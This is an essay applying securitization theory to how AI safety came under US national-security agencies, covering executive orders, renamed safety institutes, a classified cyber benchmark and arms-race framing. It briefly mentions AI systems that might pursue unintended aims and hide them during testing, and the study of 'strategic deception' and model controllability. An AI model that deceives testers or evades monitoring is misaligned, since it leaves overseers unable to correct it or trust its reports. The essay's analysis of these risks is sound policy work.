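# Can AI safety be moved back out of national-security framing?

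## What it means for an issue to be treated as national security

AI safety is the work of preventing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or behaviour that its developers did not intend. Since 2023, and especially in 2026, governments have handled a growing part of this work through intelligence agencies, export controls and classified tests. This affects whether they can ban or pause some kinds of AI development, how much they tell the public about the risks, and whether rival states can check that each is keeping an agreement. Other issues, including encryption, have come under the control of security agencies and later left it, and their history is the best evidence on whether AI safety could do the same.

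*Security framing* means describing an issue as a threat to the survival of a state, or of something else that needs protection. *Security treatment* means handling an issue through security agencies, secrecy or emergency powers, however officials describe it. The two often occur together, but a government can use either without the other.

### How an issue becomes a security matter

Political scientists call the process of turning an issue into a security matter *securitization*. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the standard account of it in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the main book of the Copenhagen School. Scholars in the 1990s were arguing over whether "security" should extend beyond armies and borders to cover poverty, human rights and the environment. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde distrusted this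 broader use because they thought the word would bring in the state and its emergency practices. They kept the old meaning of security as survival and asked how an issue comes to count as a matter of survival.

The number of people a threat kills does not by itself determine whether it is treated as national security. Suppose smoke from a power station kills two hundred people in a city over a year, and a missile kills two hundred people in the same city in one night. The smoke will probably lead to inspections, lawsuits and a long dispute over who pays for filters. After the missile, the government may close the airspace, call up reservists and classify what it knows, and few people will ask for a cost-benefit study first. Andrej Zwitter and Jaap de Wilde compare some 150,000 road deaths a year in 56 countries with a worldwide average of 5,312 deaths a year from terrorism between 1994 and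 2004, when terrorism was a top priority of security policy and road accidents were not.

The 1998 account breaks the response to the missile into steps. Someone with authority (the *securitizing actor*), typically a minister or a military leader, declares that something (the *referent object*) faces a threat to its existence. The referent object is often the state, but it can be an economy, a nation's identity or an ecosystem. Buzan and Wæver later used *macrosecuritization* for cases in which it is larger than any state, such as all of humanity. An audience, which may be the public or only a circle of politicians or officers, then accepts or rejects the claim. If the audience accepts it, measures that would ordinarily break the rules become legitimate, from surveillance and the suspension of civil rights to war. Until the audience accepts it, the declaration is only a *securitizing move*,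 and many such moves fail.

Acceptance moves the issue along a scale that runs from matters the state leaves alone, to political matters, which people fight over in public through budgets, elections and ordinary law, to securitized matters, which officials handle outside the usual procedures. Buzan and Wæver's 2003 definition, quoted in Stritzel (2007), ends with the purpose of securitization: "to enable a call for urgent and exceptional measures".

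Securitization theory treats calling something a security threat as an act. It builds on the philosopher J. L. Austin's point that some sentences do things instead of describing them. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory*, a textbook introduction, repeats the theory's own examples of betting, making a promise and naming a ship. Wæver wrote in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), the chapter that launched the theory, that calling a development a security threat gives a state's representative "a special right to use whatever means are necessary" to stop it. He thought elites' self-serving use of this right was hard to avoid.

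The missile can still be real, because the theory concerns only how people come to treat a danger. A real danger may go decades without being treated as a security issue, and treating it as one does not guarantee protection. Vuori (2025), in *Securitization as a context-changing speech act*, describes securitization as neither necessary nor sufficient for warding off a threat.

Scholars disagree about when a securitization has succeeded. The 1998 book requires an existential threat, emergency action and a break with the rules that alters relations between the parties. Rita Floyd, in *Extraordinary or ordinary emergency measures* (2016), drops the requirement that an audience agree. Vuori keeps the audience but distinguishes audiences that lend moral support, such as a crowd cheering a minister who warns of catastrophe, from those that can grant new rights and powers, such as a legislature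 that can pass an emergency law.

### Security by routine

Many issues seem to become security matters without any dramatic speech. Balzacq (2011), in *Securitization Theory*, writes that many security problems develop "with little if any discursive design". A rival school of research builds on that observation by studying those who work in security: police, soldiers, customs officers, border guards, intelligence staff and the private companies that serve them. These professions cooperate, but they also compete for missions and standing. As they take on tasks and tools, more issues come to be treated as security matters, whether or not anyone planned it.

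The main example in *Security Practices* (Balzacq, Basaran and colleagues, 2010) is the line between police and army. Over the nineteenth century most Western countries came to reserve soldiers for war abroad and police for order at home. Since the 1970s that line has blurred. Police forces work across borders against terrorism and organized crime, and armies have taken up peacekeeping abroad and counter-terrorism at home. Balzacq and colleagues attribute the blurring more to struggles among the professions themselves than to any dramatic change in crime or violence. They also argue that a country that puts soldiers on its streets in an emergency does not simply return to the earlier arrangement afterwards, because the deployment has already changed who does what. Jef Huysmans's *What's in an act?* (2011) uses the term "little security nothings" for the banal practices and devices that now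 do much of what speeches once did.

According to Vuori, Wæver objects to this approach because studying everything people do around an issue ends up mapping the entire social situation, and because it explains decisions by their causes when politicians should be held responsible for their choices. Lene Hansen's *Reconstructing desecuritisation* (2011) partly joins the two views. When a security practice continues without anyone defending it, she suggests, audiences may have approved it so often that nobody needs to ask them again. If no one ever approved it, critics can bring it to public attention, and the politician formally in charge must then either defend it or rein it in. Balzacq calls the two views ideal types that real studies usually mix.

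A mixture of the two views seems right for most modern agencies. A legislature creates an agency after a scare, and twenty years later its staff renew contracts and clearances without anyone mentioning survival. The difference between the views still matters to people who want to move an issue out of national security. Better arguments might be enough if speeches keep it there, but if routines do, people may accept the arguments without much changing. A contributor to Duck of Minerva's *Securitization Forum*, a debate among scholars of the theory, grants that many security policies are path-dependent, meaning that earlier choices narrow later ones, but denies that circumstances can ever make it impossible to move an issue back out.

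### Four ways out

*Desecuritization* is the return of an issue from exceptional measures to what the 1998 book calls "the normal bargaining process of the political sphere". The Copenhagen authors prefer it as a long-term aim, but not in every case. Wæver allowed that some prospects are worrying enough to justify securitizing an issue to prevent the worst. Some critics hold that climate change is such a case, since treating it as an emergency might free up resources that are unavailable through ordinary politics. Anyone who thinks that advanced AI could kill everyone has reason to take that argument seriously.

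Hansen read the case studies that other scholars had published and found that they were using one word for four different things.

In *stabilization*, the conflict remains but the parties handle it in other terms. Her model is détente, the easing of the Cold War in the 1970s and 1980s. Western governments accepted for the time being that the communist regimes of Eastern Europe would stay, and in return tried to negotiate over trade, travel and human rights instead of treating them as threats. Willy Brandt, the West German chancellor, spoke of stabilizing the status quo in order to overcome it. The drawbacks are that the policy props up whoever is in power and that, because the conflict remains, the parties can go back to treating these issues as threats.

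*Replacement* means that one threat leaves the security agenda as another takes its place. For example, Turkey's relations with Syria and Iran eased in the 2000s while northern Iraq became a security issue. The political theorist Andreas Behnke argues that replacement must always happen, because a political community needs an enemy to hold it together. Hansen treats that as one position among several, and the next form she describes gives grounds for doubting it.

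That form is *rearticulation*, in which a political solution removes the threat and ordinary politics resumes. Denmark fought wars over its southern border in 1848–50 and 1864. A referendum in 1920, followed by policies to protect the minorities on both sides, made the border a political question, and eventually it was hardly disputed at all. The minorities did not find new enemies. Hansen cautions that later politicians can always revive a settled conflict.

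The last form, *silencing*, is undesirable because an issue stops being treated as a security matter without becoming a political one. Megan MacKenzie studied Sierra Leone after its civil war, where aid programmes treated male ex-fighters as a danger to the peace and paid for their return to civilian life. The same programmes classed women who had fought as victims or camp followers, so the women missed out on the money and attention. Hansen finds this form the hardest to fit into the theory, since desecuritization is supposed to end in public debate. For AI safety, silencing would mean that security agencies dropped the subject and no one else took it up.

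### Why a declaration does not work

A government cannot bring about any of these outcomes by announcing that the threat is over. Hansen, following Wæver, imagines an official saying "I hereby declare this issue to no longer be a threat", and points out that the official is still speaking the language of security. After the announcement, the authorities still judge how dangerous the issue is, and they can declare it a threat again.

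This rests on Wæver's claim that security and insecurity are not opposites. In the political sense, people in both conditions have a threat in mind, but only those who are secure have a response to it. When people see no threat, they don't think about the matter in terms of security at all. Danish ministers, for example, don't regularly reassure the public that Germany will not invade. Wæver concludes that an issue can leave security framing only if people stop using security vocabulary to discuss it.

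Instead, the change is slower and mostly indirect. Officials begin to deal with the other side as an ordinary partner in talks about fisheries or visas, and those dealings make it less of an enemy. Sometimes the security claim stops working. Wæver describes the fall of the communist regimes in 1989 this way, saying that when the final crisis came, no one in the ruling circle wanted to call the others to order. Secrecy can delay all of this. Hansen notes that securitizing an issue gives officials grounds for withholding information, so a public that would have wanted the issue returned to ordinary politics may never learn enough to ask for it.

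### Language, institutions and legal powers

The argument against declarations applies to language but not to law. A legislature can end a legal power by repealing a statute, and a president can end one by revoking an order, even if people are still frightened. Vuori gives a theoretical reason for treating language and law separately. Securitization can stir up feelings in an audience, and it can also create rights, duties and authorizations. These are separate effects that need separate study. He leaves the question of how people dismantle them for another article.

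Security treatment can therefore be split into three layers: the language people use about an issue, the institutions that handle it, and the legal powers those institutions hold. This split is a working tool for comparing cases and is not taken from securitization theorists.

Reversal in *language* means that officials and their opponents argue about the issue in terms of cost, rights, health or fairness, and people can oppose a measure without being accused of endangering the country. Softer words alone are weak evidence of reversal. Hansen gives the example of politicians who stop calling immigrants a threat and say instead that they would be "better helped in their own environments", while border controls continue unchanged.

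In the *institutional* layer, reversal means that security agencies give up the lead and a civilian body takes over the decisions, with the budget and staff to make them. Renaming an agency does not count, and neither does setting up a civilian office if an intelligence agency still controls what information it can see.

The test for *legal powers* is stricter and easier to apply. The power must have expired, or the legislature, the executive or a court must have ended it. If officials have only stopped using it, later officials can still use it.

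Each layer can change without the others. In the *Security Practices* example, the emergency that brought soldiers onto the streets can end while the new division of labour between army and police stays. Conversely, a government can repeal a control for commercial reasons and still describe the technology as a danger to the nation. A claim that an issue has "left" national security is therefore of little use unless it specifies which layer has changed.

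### Safety and security

*Safety* means preventing harm from any cause, while *security* means defending against an adversary who intends the harm and will adapt to the defence. An engineer who tests a bridge for metal fatigue is doing safety work, and a guard who watches it for saboteurs is doing security work, though both want to keep the bridge standing.

Wæver's clearest example of the difference was the environment. In the late 1980s activists and then governments began to speak of "environmental security", hoping the phrase would attract money and attention. Wæver thought the phrase fit poorly, because security as states have practised it concerns one side trying to impose its will on another, and environmental damage is mostly unintentional. He cites Richard Moss, who warned that the label would prompt the kind of centralized state response that suits an armed attack but does little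 for a global environmental problem. Wæver added that people who look for threats beyond their own borders tend to overlook what they contribute to the problem. Buzan leaned towards treating pollution as part of economics, so that producers and consumers would have to count its costs.

Much of AI safety resembles the environmental case. A company that releases a model with undetected faults has no hostile intent, and its own government may be better placed to correct it than any foreign power. Other parts are security work by any definition, such as preventing the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. The vocabulary has already shifted towards security. For example, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025.

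AI also blurs the distinction in a way that pollution does not, because an AI system might adapt to being tested. Some researchers fear systems that pursue aims their developers never gave them and hide this during testing. The people testing such a system would need some of the habits of counter-intelligence, even if no foreign state were involved. Security methods therefore have a place in AI safety, but whether security agencies should run the tests and whether the results should be secret are separate questions.

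## How AI safety came under national-security agencies

AI safety came under security agencies over about three years, though the language, institutions and legal powers did not all change together. In January 2025 the US government gave up a power over AI companies based on a defence statute, but over the next two years it gave security agencies more and more of the AI safety work.

### Civilian departments, defence powers

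On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed the first long US order on advanced AI, the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Its aims went well beyond security and included protecting workers from undue surveillance and advancing equity. But its reporting rules for the companies building the largest models relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence. Under these rules, any developer training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to notify the Commerce Department, a civilian agency, and share the results of its safety tests.

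The Commerce Department also set up the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency that sets technical standards. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute their major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests, and other leading companies had not signed them. Government testing was therefore already largely closed to the public while a civilian agency still ran it.

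In his National Security Memorandum of October 2024, Biden told the security agencies to adopt AI faster and divided the testing of companies' models among several bodies. The AI Safety Institute remained the companies' main contact. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government systems, was to develop classified tests of what models could do in cyber-attacks. The Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, was to test for nuclear and radiological dangers.

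President Donald Trump rescinded the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, ending the duty to report large training runs. This reversed the security treatment in law, but Trump did it to free companies from regulation and did not transfer the power to a civilian authority. The 2024 memorandum, which gave the NSA a role, stayed in force until June 2026.

### The renamed institutes

Security officials were close to the British institute from the beginning. In 2023, the advisory board of the taskforce that became the institute included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, during the Munich Security Conference. He announced closer work with the defence ministry's science laboratory and a new team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI, such as fraud and child sexual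 abuse images. He said the institute would not deal with bias or freedom of speech.

Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change, which was largely true of its work on loss of control. In July 2025 the institute announced a £15 million programme of research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. The renaming changed the institute's language and some of its priorities, but it stayed in the science and technology department. Its legal powers did not change either, so it still could not compel companies to submit models.

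In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had long used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. But the agenda he gave CAISI was mostly about national security. Its staff were to work with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies to test models for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks, and to examine foreign models for hidden backdoors. CAISI kept the voluntary agreements with companies, and its evaluations were to be unclassified. The agenda did not include fairness and workers' rights, which Biden's order had covered.

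CAISI has a weak legal basis. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, complains in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* that Congress has neither authorized the centre by statute nor funded it properly. An administration can therefore move CAISI's work elsewhere without asking Congress, and in June 2026 Trump assigned other agencies to lead testing for cyber risks.

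### Mythos and the order of June 2026

The immediate cause was Anthropic's model Claude Mythos. Anthropic discovered that it could find thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) describes this ability as unintended. Anthropic held the model back and gave a preview to 150 organizations and experts in cyber defence, hoping they could repair the flaws before criminals or foreign governments found them.

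White House staff drafted an order that would have given the government 90 days with such models before release. Trump rejected it in May 2026, hours before he was due to sign, telling reporters that he did not want to get in the way of the United States' lead over China. The version he signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI who reportedly led the opposition to the first draft, said the shorter period would let companies comply without delaying their releases. The NSA got a role in testing commercial models because of fears about hackers, but concern about losing to China limited what it could ask for.

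Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, does not name Mythos or any other model, and it does not contain the word "safety". Section 3 gave three officials 60 days to set up a system of tests. They were the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War (acting through the Director of the NSA) and the Secretary of Homeland Security (acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA, a civilian agency that defends government networks). They had to consult the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, but Commerce no longer had the lead.

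The system starts with a classified benchmark that tests a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". Officials then set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The Director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the Director of CISA and others. The phrase could refer to setting the threshold, deciding whether a particular model has crossed it, or both, but in each case the head of an intelligence agency decides. Officials share the assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may never see the assessment of its own model.

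The rest of section 3 describes a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask the government whether a model it is still building would count as covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and insider risk. It can also work with officials to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to get the model early.

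The 30 days come before the company releases the model to those partners. Breaking Defense and others describe them as 30 days before publication, which is less precise than the order's text. If a company planned to release a new model to a group of banks on 1 September and to the public on 1 October, government testers could have it from 2 August, about two months before the public. The order does not set the time between the partner release and the public release.

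Developers can refuse all of this, but they cannot refuse the designation, as Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, has pointed out. The designation creates no legal duty by itself, and under the last paragraph of section 3, nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

Lawyers and policy analysts doubt that the scheme will stay as light as it is on paper. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, warns that the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, already calls it a "de facto" licensing system. The administration finalized the framework in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, but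 had not published it when Conner wrote in mid-October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. In June 2026, the administration had also used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its most capable models. This showed that it could compel a company by other means, which gives developers a reason to cooperate with a voluntary scheme.

The Congressional Research Service sees weaknesses on the government's side too. Major developers might decline to take part, 30 days might be too short to find the risks, and the order provides no new money. It also points out that federal systems holding sensitive details about models would become a target.

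Trump's order is closer to security by routine than to a completed securitization under the Copenhagen School's strict test, since it breaks no rules and gives officials no emergency power over developers. The NSA now has a test, a threshold and a reason to contact AI companies regularly, and its staff can keep using them after people have forgotten Mythos.

### The intelligence agencies take the lead

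On 5 June Trump replaced Biden's 2024 memorandum with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes this as a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption. Most of the new memorandum concerns the AI that soldiers and intelligence officers use. For instance, agencies must make sure that no supplier can switch off or secretly alter a system they depend on.

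Trump gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to partner with willing companies, through the NSA's AI Security Center, to protect the companies' most advanced technology. One threat is distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs. Officials may help companies vet staff, guard data centres and run joint attack exercises. The memorandum also makes foreign "AI governance and policies" that threaten the United States a priority for intelligence collection, alongside foreign technology, so American intelligence agencies can target another country's AI regulation if they consider it a threat.

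In October 2026 President Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of AI policy across the government. Clayton leads a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October. The name follows an order Trump had signed the week before, telling agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Under its charter, quoted in Riley (2026), *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*, the group must plan for AI-enabled threats to society "while preventing overregulation and regulatory capture". Clayton has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on the technology's risks and opportunities and on how the government handles the disclosure of security breaches. Recommendations will follow on how agencies can respond better with powers they already hold, so the task force does not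 by itself change the law.

The force's membership is more mixed than its leadership. The vice president and the defence and Treasury secretaries sit on it. Riley lists three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer-protection agency; Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. But Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, says Ferguson leads the group jointly with Clayton. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), Trump said the force would reach out to consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

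Clayton's public statements suggest that he won't run the force as an economic regulator would, although he used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. He has called AI a national security issue, and he told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high". In securitization theory's terms, the referent object (the thing to be protected) in that second remark is America's lead over other countries. Protecting that lead can mean accepting more risk to the people whom a faulty AI system might harm, who are a different referent object.

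### The United States, the European Union and China

Other governments did not follow the same path. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) compares official US, EU and Chinese policy texts from 2023 to 2025. These include the EU's AI Act, Biden's 2023 order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative, but the paper does not give the total number of texts.

They moved a window fifteen words long through each set of texts and recorded which terms appeared together inside it. To separate real associations from those that arise because both words are common, they used normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

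NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) · P(y))] ÷ −log₂ P(x, y)

Here P(x) is the share of windows that contain term x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both terms. A score of 0 means two terms appear together as often as chance would predict, and 1 means neither appears without the other. Guo and Zhang then drew each government's vocabulary as a network. Degree centrality measures how many other terms a term connects to. Eigenvector centrality gives more weight to links to well-connected terms, and Guo and Zhang take it as a sign of where officials exercise power.

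| Measure | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest degree centrality | high risk (0.367) | risk (0.388) | *anquan* (0.286) |
| Highest eigenvector centrality | conformity assessment (0.455) | education (0.437) | generated content (0.484) |
| Closest associates of "safety" (NPMI) | health (0.517), security (0.319) | robustness (0.383), reliability (0.342) | stability (0.242), evaluation (0.226) |

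Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same words for different things. European officials treat AI as a product that needs a certificate before sale, much like a medical device. American officials treat it as a system that engineers can make more reliable, with rules that vary by sector. Chinese officials treat it as a service that must not disturb social order. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and in the Chinese texts it links technical matters such as models and data to how society is governed.

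The finding that Americans understand safety as robustness is weak and may come from one or two sentences. "Safety" occurs only 26 times in the US texts. In the paper's counts, "robustness" and "reliability" each appear in just fifteen windows, which is what a single use of each word would produce if the window moves one word at a time. The European link between safety and health is much firmer, since "health" appears in 975 windows. The US texts also predate the order, the memorandum and the task force of 2026, and Trump had rescinded Biden's order by then.

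Guo and Zhang also argue that the differences are too deep for technical adjustments to bring the three systems into line. Patterns in wording cannot establish this, and they accept that officials may not enforce policies as written. Their comparison is more useful for showing where a return to civilian control would have to start. Much of European AI safety never left civilian control, because certifying products is ordinary regulation and the EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military or national-security purposes. In China, officials who wanted to separate safety from security would first have to distinguish the two, because the usual Chinese word means both.

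### What is under security treatment and what is not

In the United States at the end of 2026, models' ability to carry out cyber-attacks is the part of AI safety most fully treated as a national-security matter. The tests are secret, and the head of an intelligence agency decides what the results mean. Model theft ranks second. Under the June memorandum, the NSA and other security agencies help companies guard their weights and prevent distillation, but only if the companies want the help.

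Security agencies are involved in a different way when the risk is weapons of mass destruction. The two renamed institutes, not the benchmark in Executive Order 14409, assess whether a model could help someone make a pathogen or a nerve agent. The institutes are civilian bodies, but they do this work with defence and intelligence agencies. Much of the knowledge needed to judge a model's answers was secret long before anyone worried about AI.

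Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it, is only partly included. The June memorandum requires that AI adopted by the security agencies be "steerable" and "controllable", and defines "controllable" as the ability to monitor and correct a system. These are central aims of AI safety research, but the requirement covers only the government's own systems. Deceiving its developers would not make a commercial model a covered frontier model, because the benchmark measures cyber ability. Some in Congress want to go further. A draft amendment from June 2026 lists "model autonomy" and "strategic deception" among the abilities that defence planners should study, and calls for war games on how advanced AI could cause a national-security crisis (House Rules Committee, 2026).

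Harm to consumers and workers mostly falls outside the national-security framing. Biden's 2023 executive order addressed algorithmic discrimination, but federal officials largely dropped the issue when Trump rescinded the order. This could have become a case of what Hansen calls silencing, but state legislatures took the issue up. Colorado, for example, passed a law against algorithmic discrimination, and the law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports that the Justice Department has joined the AI company xAI's lawsuit against it.

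State transparency laws also fall outside the national-security agencies. California and New York have passed laws requiring the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and these continue alongside the federal order. The administration opposes many state AI laws, but it does not rely on secrecy or national security to do so. In a December 2025 order, the White House (2025) told officials to identify state laws that might violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech by forcing developers to disclose information. Members of both parties have also circulated a draft bill that would temporarily override some state AI laws. Supporters and opponents can contest it publicly in Congress and the courts.

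## What security treatment does to bans and pauses

People who call for a ban on some kind of AI may want a government to impose it on companies in its own territory. Or they may want a mutual prohibition, in which rival states each agree not to build something as long as the others don't either.

Security powers make the first kind quick, because a president can use them without waiting for Congress. In June 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its most capable models, without needing a new law. Sometimes officials only have to ask. The *New York Times* reported that in early December the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography.

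But officials who see AI as a contest for national survival will hesitate to slow their own companies down. In May 2026 Trump rejected the 90-day testing period, citing the US lead over China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that when policymakers conflate AI leadership with national security, they turn choices with several reasonable answers into "binary questions of national survival". Companies use the same argument. In 2025 Amazon told the government that US economic and security interests were "best served by policies that enhance technological dynamism and open markets". Security powers are therefore better suited to stopping one release or one leak than to slowing development in general.

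A mutual prohibition is harder because no government can order a rival to comply. Each state has to prefer mutual restraint to its own lead, and most of the argument about security framing is about whether that framing makes states value the lead more.

### Ten attempts to protect humanity

In his doctoral dissertation at the University of Toronto, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2023), the political scientist Nathan Sears examined why states so rarely take extraordinary action against dangers to everyone. He studied ten attempts at macrosecuritization that aimed to protect humanity as a whole. *Against Aschenbrenner* (2024), an essay Gideon Futerman wrote under the pen name Deogin, lists them: international control of atomic energy, the spread of nuclear weapons, biological weapons, the ozone hole, nuclear winter (the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause),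 global warming, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, AI, the climate emergency and the loss of biodiversity.

Four of the ten attempts were at least partial successes: the ozone hole, nuclear winter, nuclear non-proliferation and biological weapons. Sears counted an attempt as a failure if someone with a reasonable claim to speak on the issue presented it as an existential threat to humanity and offered a way to survive it, but states did not respond in a way "sufficient to reduce or neutralize the danger".

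In his explanation, leaders choose between two accounts of the same danger. *Humanity securitization* treats the technology itself as a threat to everyone, which encourages mutual restraint. *National securitization* treats a rival who might get the technology first as the threat, which encourages leaders to try to get it before them. No world authority can act for humanity, so the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree on humanity securitization. According to the dissertation's abstract, reprinted in the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, macrosecuritization fails when "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat".

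Sears examined three cases in detail: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014. He explained leaders' choice of account with three variables: how stable the distribution of power between states is, how much influence the advocates of each account have at home, and what the leaders themselves believe about the threat. In the atomic case, the great powers at first showed interest in international control but then decided that losing an arms race was the greater danger.

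Sears's coding is open to dispute. Haydn Belfield, an existential risk researcher who knew Sears, asks in *Nathan Sears* (2023) whether the Biological Weapons Convention should count as a success when the Soviet Union cheated and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. He also asks why Sears left out the limits on missile defence, which he considers an excellent example of cooperation between great powers. The first objection turns on how success is defined. The great powers did agree on biological weapons, but it is doubtful that their response was enough to neutralize the danger. Uchaev and Kvartalnov, in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024), are stricter than Sears and find no successful attempt at macrosecuritization for either nuclear weapons or climate change.

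The ten cases are also not fully independent, because four concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate. The successes tended to require little sacrifice from the great powers. Protecting the ozone layer meant replacing a group of industrial chemicals, and non-proliferation let the existing nuclear powers keep their arsenals. Where a technology offers a large military advantage, leaders may adopt the national framing because of that advantage, and might refuse restraint however the issue was framed. The cases show that national framing and failure occur together, but they are much weaker evidence that the framing causes the failure.

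Other critics question Sears's preferred alternative. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, think he is too positive about security as a way of protecting humanity. Particular governments would still hold the emergency powers used in humanity's name, and Sears himself asked who gets to define "humanity" and for what purpose. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, doubts that national security and the security of humanity can be separated, since a policy that ignores humanity's survival also fails to protect the nation's. On this view, leaders can accept limits while still caring about their own country, but they first have to conclude that an uncontrolled race endangers it.

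### The argument over *Situational Awareness*

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. He argued that superintelligence was a national security matter, that the United States had to build it first, and that the government would end up running the work in a program he called "the Project".

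Deogin replied that Aschenbrenner was helping to create the race he claimed to predict. Aschenbrenner's essays mention "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. Of their seven uses of "existential", three refer to a race with China and only one clearly refers to the danger AI poses to everyone. If Sears is right, accounts like this lead states to fail.

Deogin also argues that if superintelligence costs ten or a hundred times more than Aschenbrenner's already high estimate, only an extremely large government project could build it, and a government would prioritize such a project only if it saw AI as a matter of national survival. Without that framing, superintelligence would take longer to arrive and a pause would give up less. Aschenbrenner hoped that the United States could build a large lead and then use some of it to work on safety. Deogin doubts that security officials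 would slow down once ahead, because they often believe they are in a race when they are not. The Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb effort had failed, and during the Cold War American officials feared a "missile gap" that did not exist.

Deogin adds that a superintelligence able to defeat nuclear deterrence would give rivals a reason to attack before anyone finished it. The fear of such an attack might also lead them to negotiate. When the United States proposed international control under the Baruch Plan in 1946, it already had the bomb, and the Soviet Union would not stop building its own until the Americans gave up theirs. No one has superintelligence yet, so neither side would have to give it up.

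In a comment on Deogin's essay, Stephen Clare objected that it treats the choice as one between narratives and neglects incentives. He quoted Aschenbrenner's argument that any treaty would be unstable because "breakout" is too easy: if a few months' lead could become permanent, each side would be tempted to break the agreement and would fear that the other was about to. Clare thought Aschenbrenner too dismissive of cooperation, but he wanted Deogin to show that treating AI as a security matter is more dangerous overall than pursuing an agreement that might collapse.

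Deogin's argument also has a circularity problem. Deogin calls national framing dangerous "definitionally", because it leads to macrosecuritization failure and failure means that the danger remains. The second half of that argument is true by definition, so the case rests on the first half, the historical link between national framing and failure. Even that link would be circular if a researcher judged which account had prevailed by whether states had acted. To avoid this, the researcher would have to establish from speeches and government papers what leaders believed, and only then look at the outcome.

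Some people who fear AI catastrophe accept much of this but still want security agencies involved, because they think no one else can impose limits. Events in 2026 partly support them, since export controls did stop a company from offering its models and the civilian institutes had no comparable power. Deogin answers that governments could protect model weights and improve cybersecurity through ordinary politics. That may be true, but Congress has been slow to legislate. The case for security agencies is strongest for orders to domestic companies, since the agencies' authority at home gives a rival state no reason to trust a promise to stop.

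### A worked example

Whether a mutual pause can last depends on what each side thinks it would gain by breaking it. The following game illustrates this with invented numbers. Two states, A and B, each choose to pause or to race. If both pause, each loses 2 in forgone benefits. If both race, each has an expected loss of 20 from accidents. If only one races, the danger is smaller and each has an expected loss of 10, but the racer also gains a lead worth *w* and the other state loses *w*. The table gives A's result first.

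| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | −2, −2 | −10 − *w*, −10 + *w* |
| **A races** | −10 + *w*, −10 − *w* | −20, −20 |

If B pauses, A gets −2 by pausing and *w* − 10 by racing, so A has no reason to race unless *w* is above 8. If B races, A gets −10 − *w* by pausing and −20 by racing, so A does better to race when *w* is above 10. Above 10, then, A does better to race whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Both race and lose 20, though both would rather have paused and lost 2. When *w* is between 8 and 10, each state wants to race only if the other pauses, and the two may test which of them will give way.

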